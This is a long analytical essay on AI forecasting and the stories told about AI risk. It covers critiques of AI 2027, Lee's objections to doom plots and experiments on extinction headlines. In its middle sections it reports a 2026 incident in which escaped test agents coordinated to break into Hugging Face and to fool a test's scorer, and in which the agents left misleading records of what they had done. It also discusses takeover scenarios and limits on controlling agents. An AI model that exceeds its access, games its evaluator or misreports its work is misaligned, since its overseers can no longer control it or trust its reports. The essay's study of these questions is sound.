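In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and that their medians were somewhat later. They had been open about this at the launch. Alexander subtitled his Astral Codex Ten announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031.

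A forecaster's median is the date by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Suppose she gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the rest thinly over later decades. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030, because that is when her probabilities first add up to more than half.

Building a story out of likely steps can widen the gap. Suppose AGI requires five breakthroughs, one after another, and each has a 60% chance of taking six months and a 40% chance of taking 18. A writer who picks the likelier duration every time will write a story in which AGI arrives after 30 months. But the chance that all five take six months is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The median outcome has two delays and takes 54 months, two years longer than the story.

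Lifland pointed out an error that can work in the opposite direction. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always chooses the likeliest outcome will never include it, although it has a 52% chance of happening at least once in two years. Leaving it out makes the story too slow if the event is a breakthrough, or too fast if it is a war over Taiwan that stops the supply of chips. Lifland thought the team should perhaps have included more such events, but he also noted that critics would have seized on them. Writers who want readers to take a scenario seriously can therefore make it too tame.

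On the main points, the team tried to write what they thought most likely, then filled in details they knew were improbable. According to Lifland, the year in the title was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing in 2024. His median had moved later by the time they published, but they made few changes because moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant rewriting much of the story, which is more work than updating a number in a spreadsheet.

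### Marcus on narrative technique

Marcus argued that AI 2027 persuades readers through its storytelling rather than its forecasting. The novelist Ewan Morrison helped him identify the techniques. One was to change the subject from engineering to politics. Readers learn about Agent-3 partly from a scene in which the president's advisers have seen it in a briefing and agree that AGI is near, which makes the system feel real without explaining how anyone built it. Another was to begin in neutral language and become more emotional once readers had settled in.

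Marcus also complained that AI 2027 analysed no alternatives and gave no probabilities for them. The second ending only partly answers him, because it shares the first ending's premises and its rapid progress through 2027, so it gives readers who doubt that speed no slower scenario to consider. The supplements do contain ranges of dates, but Marcus thought they supported a weaker claim than the story made. Of the three forecasts of superhuman coding he found there, only one gave it even a 50% chance by 2027. He compared the story's effect to the Linda problem, in which people judge a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller.

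He guessed that the authors had started from a nightmare and tried to make it vivid. They described the process differently, and an outsider can't settle the question, but Lifland's account partly supports his suspicion. The team finished the computing forecast early and used its numbers in the story. The forecasts of when coding would be automated and how fast AI would improve afterwards came later, so readers were wrong to take the date as a model's output. Lifland said these later forecasts were mainly an explanation of the team's reasoning.

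### A curve that reaches infinity

The most thorough critique of the timelines supplement came from titotal, a computational physicist who read its code as well as its text. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz said everyone agreed the critique was high quality.

One of the supplement's two methods used measurements by METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person needs. Lifland and a colleague started from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, which they expected to double in 4.5 months. Lifland gave a 45% chance that later doublings would take the same time, 45% that they would get faster and 10% that they would get slower. In the faster case, each doubling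 took 10% less time than the one before.

That 10% has a dramatic consequence. The first *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

Ten doublings, which would take the horizon from 15 minutes to 256 hours, need 45 months at a steady pace but only 29 on the accelerating path. On that path, the infinitely many doublings that follow take another 16 months in total, so the curve reaches infinity 45 months after it starts. This is true for any starting horizon, even a nanosecond.

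The formula might still be a fair approximation for a year or two, as titotal acknowledged, but only if there were good reasons for choosing it. The early version of the model treated the 10% reduction in each doubling time as certain, with little justification. If each doubling took 1% less time, the curve would not reach infinity for 37 years. titotal also found that one argument for acceleration counted against it. According to the supplement, companies now release models sooner after training them than they used to. But this makes recent progress look faster than it was, because the older models were ready well before the public saw them.

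Lifland checked titotal's critique for factual errors, agreed with some of it and promised to remove the argument about release dates. By then he had published a version of the model that treated the 10% as uncertain. He still argued for acceleration, telling AXRP that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, so if such systems are coming, the trend must bend upwards at some point. In his newer model he gave acceleration about a 90% chance, with a wide range of possible rates.

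This is a reasonable argument that the curve bends eventually, but it doesn't show when. Lifland called the difficulty of choosing the curve's shape one of the method's two biggest limitations, and admitted that his belief in acceleration depended little on past data. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were describing the time-horizon method as having "huge weaknesses", and had added methods based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). titotal's criticism of the model was largely correct, but it did less to undermine the date, which originally came from Kokotajlo's judgement.

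### The authors mark their own work

In early 2026, Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, graded its predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concluded that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a change that the scenario expected to take ten months would take about 15.

| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
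|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months, in the authors' estimate |

The 65% figure depends on how the graders weighted the results. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, where progress mostly kept pace with the scenario. Averaging over broad categories gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders chose the category method, which gave lower figures, because they did not want computing power to dominate the result.

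The category that did especially badly was uplift, the speed-up that AI gives to AI research. A METR trial that came out after the scenario found that experienced programmers took longer when they could use the AI tools of early 2025, so AI Futures Project decided that its starting estimate had been too high. In a reply to a reader, it said that uplift in late 2025 was about where it had thought uplift was in early 2025. One of the graders added, in a discussion at Second Thoughts, that the category's very low score mostly reflected this revised starting estimate rather than slow growth in uplift.

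The authors judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, but they were grading their own work, which matters more for predictions of this kind. They had written that companies would update models so frequently that "finishes training" would be a misnomer, and they counted this as correct because several OpenAI models were probably continuations of the same one. One reader would have given it a B or B minus, because the scenario never defined "frequently" and had led him to expect daily or weekly retraining. The authors also predicted that AI systems would no longer behave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024 unless users encouraged them. They called the "MechaHitler" chatbot incident a potential counterexample, but were unsure how much it counted because users had provoked some of the behaviour.

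Outside discussion has mostly reused the authors' own scores, but a survey of forecasters about AI in 2025 provides an independent comparison for some of the numbers. Respondents expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to be 88% by the end of the year, and it was 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that forecasters generally overshot on benchmarks, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make the most aggressive forecasts. So AI 2027 erred in the same direction as many other forecasters on test scores and revenue.

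None of this measures calibration. AI 2027 gave amounts and dates, such as 85% by mid-2025, but not the probability of reaching each amount by its date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

### From behind schedule to ahead of it

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the 21 months between publication and January 2027 become 32, so the explosive phase would start in late 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved that start to mid-2028. Over the rest of 2026, they moved their forecasts earlier several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported the first change.

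| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Median of late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | The same | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The whole team | The same | Likely in 2027 |

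The last change came after METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating inside the AI company Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI had caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure.

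In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%. The team suspected that something was wrong with the model but could not yet say what. If we credit them with foreseeing the acceleration in 2025, we should also count their later, more carefully modelled forecast that it was very unlikely.

The new evidence is also hard to check. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published report, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The main public figure came from an index that Anthropic calculates itself. On that index, its models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR's statistical range was 1.5 to 2.8. According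 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

METR also asked Anthropic's staff how much AI was helping them. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reported that those who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. These estimates may be unreliable, because METR's earlier trial with programmers suggested that people judge poorly how much AI speeds up their work.

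Some other observers accepted the direction of the update but did not go as far. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence that year as the baseline. As of November 2026, AI progress is behind the scenario's schedule on its authors' broad measure for 2025 and ahead of it on a narrower, more uncertain measure for late 2026. The narrower measure matters more to the plot because faster AI research drives the events of 2027.

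### Marcus by the same standard

Marcus's critique also made predictions, though without numbers. He thought there was only a small chance that reliable agents would truly advance AI research by the end of 2025, and he would have been astounded if they had contributed fundamentally new ideas to the field by then. He seems to have been right. AI 2027's authors concluded that by the end of the year AI systems were helping a lot with coding but less with the rest of AI research.

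He did worse on a longer-term prediction, that systems like Agent-1 would in all likelihood spend years being "just a demo, still being debugged". By September 2025 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year, which suggests that customers found it more useful than a demo. They may still have spent much time correcting its mistakes, so his doubts about reliability could still be right.

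Marcus inferred from the missed step that every later step would also be late, and that the scenario almost certainly underestimated the time left before AGI "by years if not decades". Nobody can judge the second claim yet. But if METR's estimate is right, AI sped up AI research on schedule or earlier despite a late start. That would mean each stage depended less on the one before it than Marcus or the story's chapters suggested.

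Another critic tried harder to make checkable predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027*, posted in 2025, predicted among other things that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be "meaningfully self-improving". Both predictions already look doubtful, given METR's findings and the 2026 hacking incidents involving AI agents. What counts as "scary" or "meaningfully" is still open to dispute, as "frequently" is for *AI 2027*.

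### Motives and endings

Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 mainly show that Kokotajlo and colleagues extended existing trends well. They warned in the scenario itself that their forecast was much better grounded through 2026 than afterwards. Through 2026, they relied heavily on extending straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. From 2027, the plot depends on AI accelerating its own development, which they thought might happen up to about five times slower or faster than written.

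Lifland argued that if an early chapter comes true on time, the next stage of technical progress is still more likely to be fast. His reason was that if full coding automation arrives soon, it probably required less computing power and research than many people expected, and the steps from there to superintelligence may require less too.

That reasoning doesn't extend to the systems' goals. In the story, the systems come to value for their own sake things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and said that any specific guess about an AI system's goals would be unlikely to be right. If a reader puts the chance of hostile goals at 20%, the accurate revenue forecast gives her no reason to change that estimate, because OpenAI's revenue would probably have reached $20 billion whether or not later systems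 turn out to be hostile. She might reasonably worry more about the speed, because the company in the story has only a few months to notice and fix a problem.

Trust in its authors could lead a reader to accept more of AI 2027. Kokotajlo wrote another scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in 2021, and Alexander praised its accuracy when he introduced AI 2027. *What 2026 Looks Like* anticipated several technical developments and American restrictions on chip exports, although it predicted the restrictions for 2024 and they came in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. One miss is too few to establish a pattern, but a good record on what AI systems can do does not obviously show that a forecaster can predict how people will respond to them, and the vote at the climax of AI 2027 depends on how people respond.

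A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that revenue and test scores could be graded rigorously, but that "aligned" was still a claim rather than a measurement. He hoped that research into how AI models work internally would eventually make alignment measurable. Waiting to see how the systems behave would be a poor substitute, because in the race ending they seem cooperative until they no longer need people, and in the slowdown ending they are cooperative. A reader in 2029 who saw governments and companies relying contentedly on superhuman AI could not tell from its behaviour which ending she was in.

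## Do experts and sceptics argue about AI from stock plots?

Marcus objected to the storytelling in one scenario, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee had already made a similar complaint about predictions of AI doom in general. Lee's 2024 article in Understanding AI, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, begins with *The Imitation Game*, a film about the British codebreaker Alan Turing. At its climax, Turing has an idea in a bar, races back to his machine and breaks the German codes within minutes. The real codebreakers spent months refining their methods. Turing's team in the film has about six people, but thousands worked at Bletchley Park.

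Lee thought people who predict an AI catastrophe simplify in the same way. In their stories, one moment changes everything, one superhuman system takes control, the system has human ambitions, and nobody can follow its thinking. He mainly criticised Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but he also discussed later writers, such as Holden Karnofsky and Dan Hendrycks, who expected people to lose control gradually to billions of AI systems.

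### A moment that changes everything

Bostrom described an AI system that designs a better version of itself, which designs a better one still, until the result is superintelligent, perhaps within "minutes, hours, or days". Lee accepted that AI systems would help build better ones, but not that they would improve so quickly. In Meta's report on its Llama 3.1 models, he counted more than 30 places where the company had used Llama-based models to filter or write training data. Meanwhile, the number of people credited had grown from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1. He guessed that in a few years AI agents might write 80%, 90% or 95% of the code for new models. But he expected no clear moment when they took over from programmers, and no sudden jump in productivity, because by then they would already be doing most of the work.

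One reader replied that self-improvement becomes the dominant force only when the last few human bottlenecks disappear. Simple arithmetic shows why this could matter. Suppose AI does part of a research project instantly and people do the rest at their old speed:

| Share of the work automated | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

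A laboratory could automate its research at a steady pace for years and still get most of the acceleration at the end. But that would happen only if AI took over every slow part of the research, including experiments that occupy thousands of computers for weeks.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical analysis, gives another reason to doubt Bostrom's timing. Growth can approach infinity by a fixed date, as in the curve that titotal criticised, only if the time each round of improvement takes shrinks towards zero. If every generation of AI takes at least a month to build, at most 12 can follow one another in a year, however capable each one is. The paper also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity, so the change could still be fast even if Bostrom's timescale of minutes is ruled out.

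So far, automation has been gradual, as Lee expected. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, a change that happened over many months, with no single day on which AI took over the research. But a speedup that large, if the estimate is right, fits poorly with Lee's view that each generation would make the next only a little easier to create.

The turning point in this plot, when AI research is automated and progress accelerates dramatically, has not happened and may never happen. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) investigated why experts disagreed about whether automation would cause such an acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced a 2026 statement whose signatories include chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They wrote that the leading companies believed they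 could be close to automating AI research, but that it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, called the arrival of superintelligence soon after automated research "almost the default story of AI progress", and also the strategy of the people pursuing it. Companies that organise their research around this story may make it more likely to come true, but their enthusiasm is not evidence that the step from automated research to superintelligence will be sudden.

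### One machine or many copies

Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to become a "singleton", a single entity that controls the whole world. Lee compared the singleton to a comic-book supervillain. He pointed out that AI companies run many copies of each model for different customers, because one copy cannot use all the available computing power efficiently. If a chatbot tried to take over the world, a person could ask her own AI assistant how to defend herself.

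His argument assumes that the copies will not join forces. But in July 2026 hundreds of copies did so, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and two independent research organisations published their findings in late August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

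Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately. She wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that her team instead found about 1,200 agents in contact with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database among the things the agents reached. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it had shipped.

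Lee was right to expect many systems, none of them all-powerful. But the copies did not keep one another in check, and what one agent learned was useful to the rest. He was only partly right that potential victims would have AI of their own. Hugging Face used AI to defend itself, but Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* recounts that the company turned to Chinese models because restrictions on cybersecurity abilities kept it from using the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

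The first accounts of the attack also got the motive wrong. Platformer described the models as stealing the answers to a test, and Cotra had believed the same. Her team found that most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the test's automated scorer so that they could fool it. Stealing the answers was a reasonable guess, and the heist plot is so familiar that the guess seemed to need no further explanation.

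### Ambition without greed

Lee suspected that many fears about AI depend on imagining it as a greedy or ambitious person. He wrote that Waymo's self-driving software has no personality and its memory resets after every ride, and that ChatGPT started afresh with every conversation. He could imagine a scientific chatbot suggesting that its user hack into a data centre to finish an experiment sooner, but he saw no reason to give the chatbot the power to hack into one itself.

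Later events have weakened this argument. The agents attacked Hugging Face without permission. They had been assigned the narrow goal of succeeding on a cybersecurity test, and they pursued it far beyond what the researchers intended, according to Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*. They did not need greed or hatred of people to do this. The episode resembles the story of a wish granted too literally more than the story of a creation that turns on its maker. Resetting each agent did not help much either. When one agent's run ended, others could carry on from its messages, so some projects outlasted several agents.

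Some of the behaviour Cotra saw struck her as very human. Agents pressed one another to risk failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something, and some of those that volunteered ended their runs early. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) explains why such descriptions need care. People readily see pursuit and fear in an animation of moving triangles and circles, and decades of science fiction have strengthened the habit of seeing human minds in machines. A model trained on human text will also tend to sound human, whatever is going on inside it.

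But Freire and colleagues do not think every such description is mistaken. They suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some autonomy while people set its objectives and limits. The term fits the July agents quite well, although they went beyond the limits people had set.

### The genius nobody understands

Film-makers like a genius who has to fight for his ideas against slower minds. Lee saw the same character in the argument that people could not usefully supervise a superintelligence because they would not understand its advice. He pointed out that Turing explained his machine to his superiors and made it simple enough for hundreds of women to operate. He thought people could leave short-term tactics to AI and keep the strategic choices, as a passenger in a self-driving car picks the destination.

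However, an explanation can be easy to understand and still be false. Cotra's team found misleading records of the agents' own actions in about 7% of the transcripts it studied. Competition could also weaken supervision. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that AI systems able to act directly would displace those that only give advice, because waiting for a person is slow. Lee replied that people can save time by delegating small decisions while still making the large ones themselves.

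He developed this answer in a 2025 follow-up, Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He expected ordinary methods of supervising employees, such as giving them access only to what they need and reviewing their work before using it, to work on AI agents too. He admitted that he had tired of approving a coding agent's actions while testing it and had given it blanket permission for many common commands, but he thought the limits on its access made this relatively safe. A reader objected that isolating an AI system works only if it isn't capable enough to break out.

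A year later, OpenAI's agents did break out, and according to Platformer the company did not notice for several days. Lee had expected some organisations to supervise agents badly, and he had never claimed that agents would do no harm. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI had not run its tests on computers with no internet connection. If that simple precaution would have worked, the incident is better evidence that companies neglect supervision than that supervision is impossible. That is not very reassuring, because Lee's case depended on companies having good reasons to be careful.

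Cotra drew a much larger conclusion, writing that the incident felt more than 50% of the way from the cheating by AI models that was publicly known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Saying that an event is halfway to something assumes a route and an ending, and a plot supplies both. Her 50% therefore describes progress along an assumed route, not a probability. She also expected that agents would probably be able to keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company within six months, a more specific claim that is much easier to check.

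### A scenario its authors call unrealistic

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares follow their arguments with an invented story about an AI system called Sable, which ends in ruin for humanity. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the book's website, they say they chose the story's setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They offer the story as an illustration, not a forecast, and warn that every detail is another way it could be wrong. They set it in the near future mainly because a later date would have meant inventing more technology.

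Yudkowsky and Soares also expect the real future to make a less coherent story than theirs, because it will be full of messy details that would each seem far-fetched in fiction. A time traveller's account of social media and obesity would have seemed far-fetched to people in 1925 too, since most of them had never listened to a radio or seen a refrigerator. They therefore call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

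This is candid, and it fits the research on detailed predictions. But if the true future would sound implausible, readers lose one of their usual checks, because they can't count much against a story merely for sounding implausible. They have to judge the reasons behind it, and Yudkowsky and Soares agree that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

Their main claim is that almost all routes lead to ruin, so the ending can be predicted without knowing the route. They sketch several other openings. In one, AI progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In another, there is never a breakthrough. AI systems spread slowly through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears, until one day the systems are able to cut humanity out if they act together. Lee's criticisms hardly apply to this version, because it has gradual progress, many systems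 and a threshold that may go unnoticed.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that ten or a hundred such stories might be more convincing than one. They might be, but the extra stories would not add much evidence, because two writers who expect ruin could produce a hundred stories that end in ruin whether 30% or 95% of the real routes ended that way. To estimate the proportion, they would need to pick routes without first knowing how each one ends.

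They also invite doubters to write an equally detailed story in which things go well. In their experience, these stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. But they judge what is unrealistic by the book's own arguments, so the exercise will not persuade a reader who rejects those arguments.

They add that some people find the danger far more real after vividly imagining a particular path to it. In *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a forum user recalled finding Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 but not feeling that the danger was real until the attack on Hugging Face. That attack was a real event, so unlike an invented story, it also provided new evidence.

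### "Science fiction" and the genetic fallacy

Sceptics often dismiss predictions of AI catastrophe as science fiction. Lee, a sceptic himself, found this silly, because self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. The dismissal is a genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. An experiment could confirm a chemist's idea even if the idea came from a dream.

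The origin of a belief does matter when someone offers the belief itself as evidence. Imagine a reader who puts the chance of some danger at 10% and then learns that five experts fear it. She thinks that an expert who has studied the question is twice as likely to be afraid if the danger is real. How far she should raise her estimate depends on how the five reached their opinions:

| How the experts came to fear the danger | Her new estimate |
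|---|---|
| Each studied the question independently | 78% |
| One studied it and the other four copied him | 18% |
| All five got the idea from a film that would exist either way | 10% |

In the last case she should ignore the five opinions, but she has no reason to go below her starting figure of 10%, because a bad source only removes support she thought she had. She should lower that figure only if she finds that it, too, came partly from films, as Bostrom's good-story bias would predict. If the experts also gave arguments, she can judge those on their merits, wherever the idea came from.

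With AI, a story could also help to cause the danger it describes. After the July attack on Hugging Face, one critic told Platformer's author that the model had merely been "trained on Reddit hacker stories and sci-fi". The author replied that if training a model on fiction can make the fiction come true, people should worry more. Nobody has shown that fiction caused the attack, but the intrusion would be just as real for Hugging Face if it had.

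### The moral panic

In a moral panic, public fear grows out of proportion to the danger, often with the help of campaigners and journalists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told a version of this story in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that he dismissed critics as "Luddites" or "communists" and associated their views with Frankenstein and the Terminator. His alternative also has a simple plot, in which entrepreneurs build an age of abundance and regulators stand in their way.

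To show that a fear is out of proportion, a sceptic first has to estimate the danger. This may be easy for an old scare, because the harm has had decades to appear. But sceptics who call the fear of a still-changing technology a "panic" are assuming that the danger is smaller than feared, which is the point in dispute and can't be settled by ridiculing Frankenstein.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared Andreessen's manifesto with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's warning about extinction and a statement by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which concentrates on present harms to marginalised people. They concluded that all three camps present AI's path as fixed and so narrow the choice of policies. Their evidence is thin, since they read one text from each camp and simple plots are easiest to find in manifestos. They also report that the Distributed AI Research Institute's writers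 do not treat AI as inevitable and think people can refuse it, which counts against the conclusion.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Some critical scholars tell a story in which AI companies are the villains. A product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful, so talk of extinction can attract attention and investment. It may also distract from harms that companies are causing now. In *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2025), Rainer Rehak objected that describing AI systems as independent agents diverts attention from the organisations that build and use them. He suggested that business motives and science fiction might help explain why people still discuss artificial general intelligence so much.

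*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. Many authors presented AI as humanity's rival, and some described it as emerging suddenly. Almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and politics. This supports Lee's suspicion that the debate leaves out the thousands of people at Bletchley Park, although the review excluded the blogs and books where much of that debate takes place.

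Bareis and colleagues also claim that powerful companies hype artificial general intelligence to raise their own value. Reading papers about existential risk cannot establish this motive. Companies may well benefit from the talk, but showing that they spread it for this reason takes further evidence, such as internal documents. Even proof of the motive would not show that the danger is small, because companies can profit from talk of a danger that is real.

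Not everyone's behaviour fits the theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to halt or strictly regulate AI development, which would be disastrous for AI companies. Andreessen invests in technology and mocks the warnings. Yet Bareis and colleagues list his ties to the US vice-president among the factors that moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, which is hard to reconcile with his manifesto. In their 2026 statement, researchers and executives asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Their case is more ambiguous, because limits on this research could cost their companies money or protect them from new rivals, depending on who writes the rules.

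The attack on Hugging Face is a clearer test of the theory, because some people told Platformer's author that the attack was a marketing stunt. He replied that OpenAI had lost control of its models, attacked a partner and drawn in law enforcement. The timing also counts against a stunt. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion the week before OpenAI accepted responsibility, and a company planning a publicity campaign is unlikely to have left the announcement to its victim. It is harder to rule out the weaker claim that OpenAI could benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' power. Platformer's author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason to check his facts but does not refute his argument.

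The incident doesn't undermine Rehak's point about responsibility. Although the agents did things that nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do, OpenAI was still responsible for running them without adequate safeguards.

People who call AI a bubble expect the story to end in a crash. A crash would show that investors had paid too much for future profits, but it would reveal much less about what the technology can do. The internet kept spreading after investors lost fortunes on internet companies around 2000.

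### False alarms and the experts' record

The false alarm plot has better evidence than the other sceptical plots. Rehak recounts that people have been announcing an imminent revolution of thinking machines for about 70 years. In 1972 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus complained of reading every day that computers could play chess, translate languages and recognise patterns, and would soon take people's jobs. Computers now do the first three very well, but decades later than the enthusiasts of 1972 claimed, so their error was more about timing than about what was possible.

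More recently, many experts have made the opposite mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, described in *Introducing LEAP*. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that leaders of AI companies were warning about. On at least one test, the panel's forecasts were too low. In the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

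The institute had found the same pattern before. In a September 2025 paper, it reported that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, which test mathematics, general knowledge and understanding of long texts.

But forecasters in the survey that Epoch AI analysed mostly overestimated test scores for 2025, so adding a fixed amount to every expert forecast would be a poor correction. The panel's members also disagreed widely, which their median doesn't show.

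The institute revised its report after critics, including titotal, pointed out an error in how it had presented one question. Panellists had predicted what share of the panel would later judge progress to be slow, moderate or rapid, not the probability of each outcome. A panellist could be certain that 20% of her colleagues would choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress had almost no chance of happening.

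How the test scores should affect someone's estimate of the risk of catastrophe depends on her reasons for it. If she thought the risk was small because powerful systems were decades away, the experts' mistakes are a reason to raise her estimate. If she expected powerful systems soon but trusted companies to control them, a surprising score on a programming test should hardly change her estimate, and what happened at Hugging Face should matter much more.

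## Do stories change how worried the public is about AI?

The complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms is partly a claim about the public, so researchers can test it. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which the essay *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI poses risks today. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the complaint into steps. Talk of extinction must have some effect, such as more hype and investment, and that effect must draw attention away from present harms. Each of these claims could be false. Investment in AI rose, for example, but the launch of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

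### Headlines about extinction

The best evidence about ordinary people comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, randomly assigned people to four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's were about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's were about AI's benefits. The fourth group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent across groups.

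Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing each of several outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed these ratings. If the headlines distracted people from present harms, the changes in the lower rows should be negative.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected *p*-value |
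|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would have a large impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
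| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *p*-value is the chance of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests, because even if all the hypotheses were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

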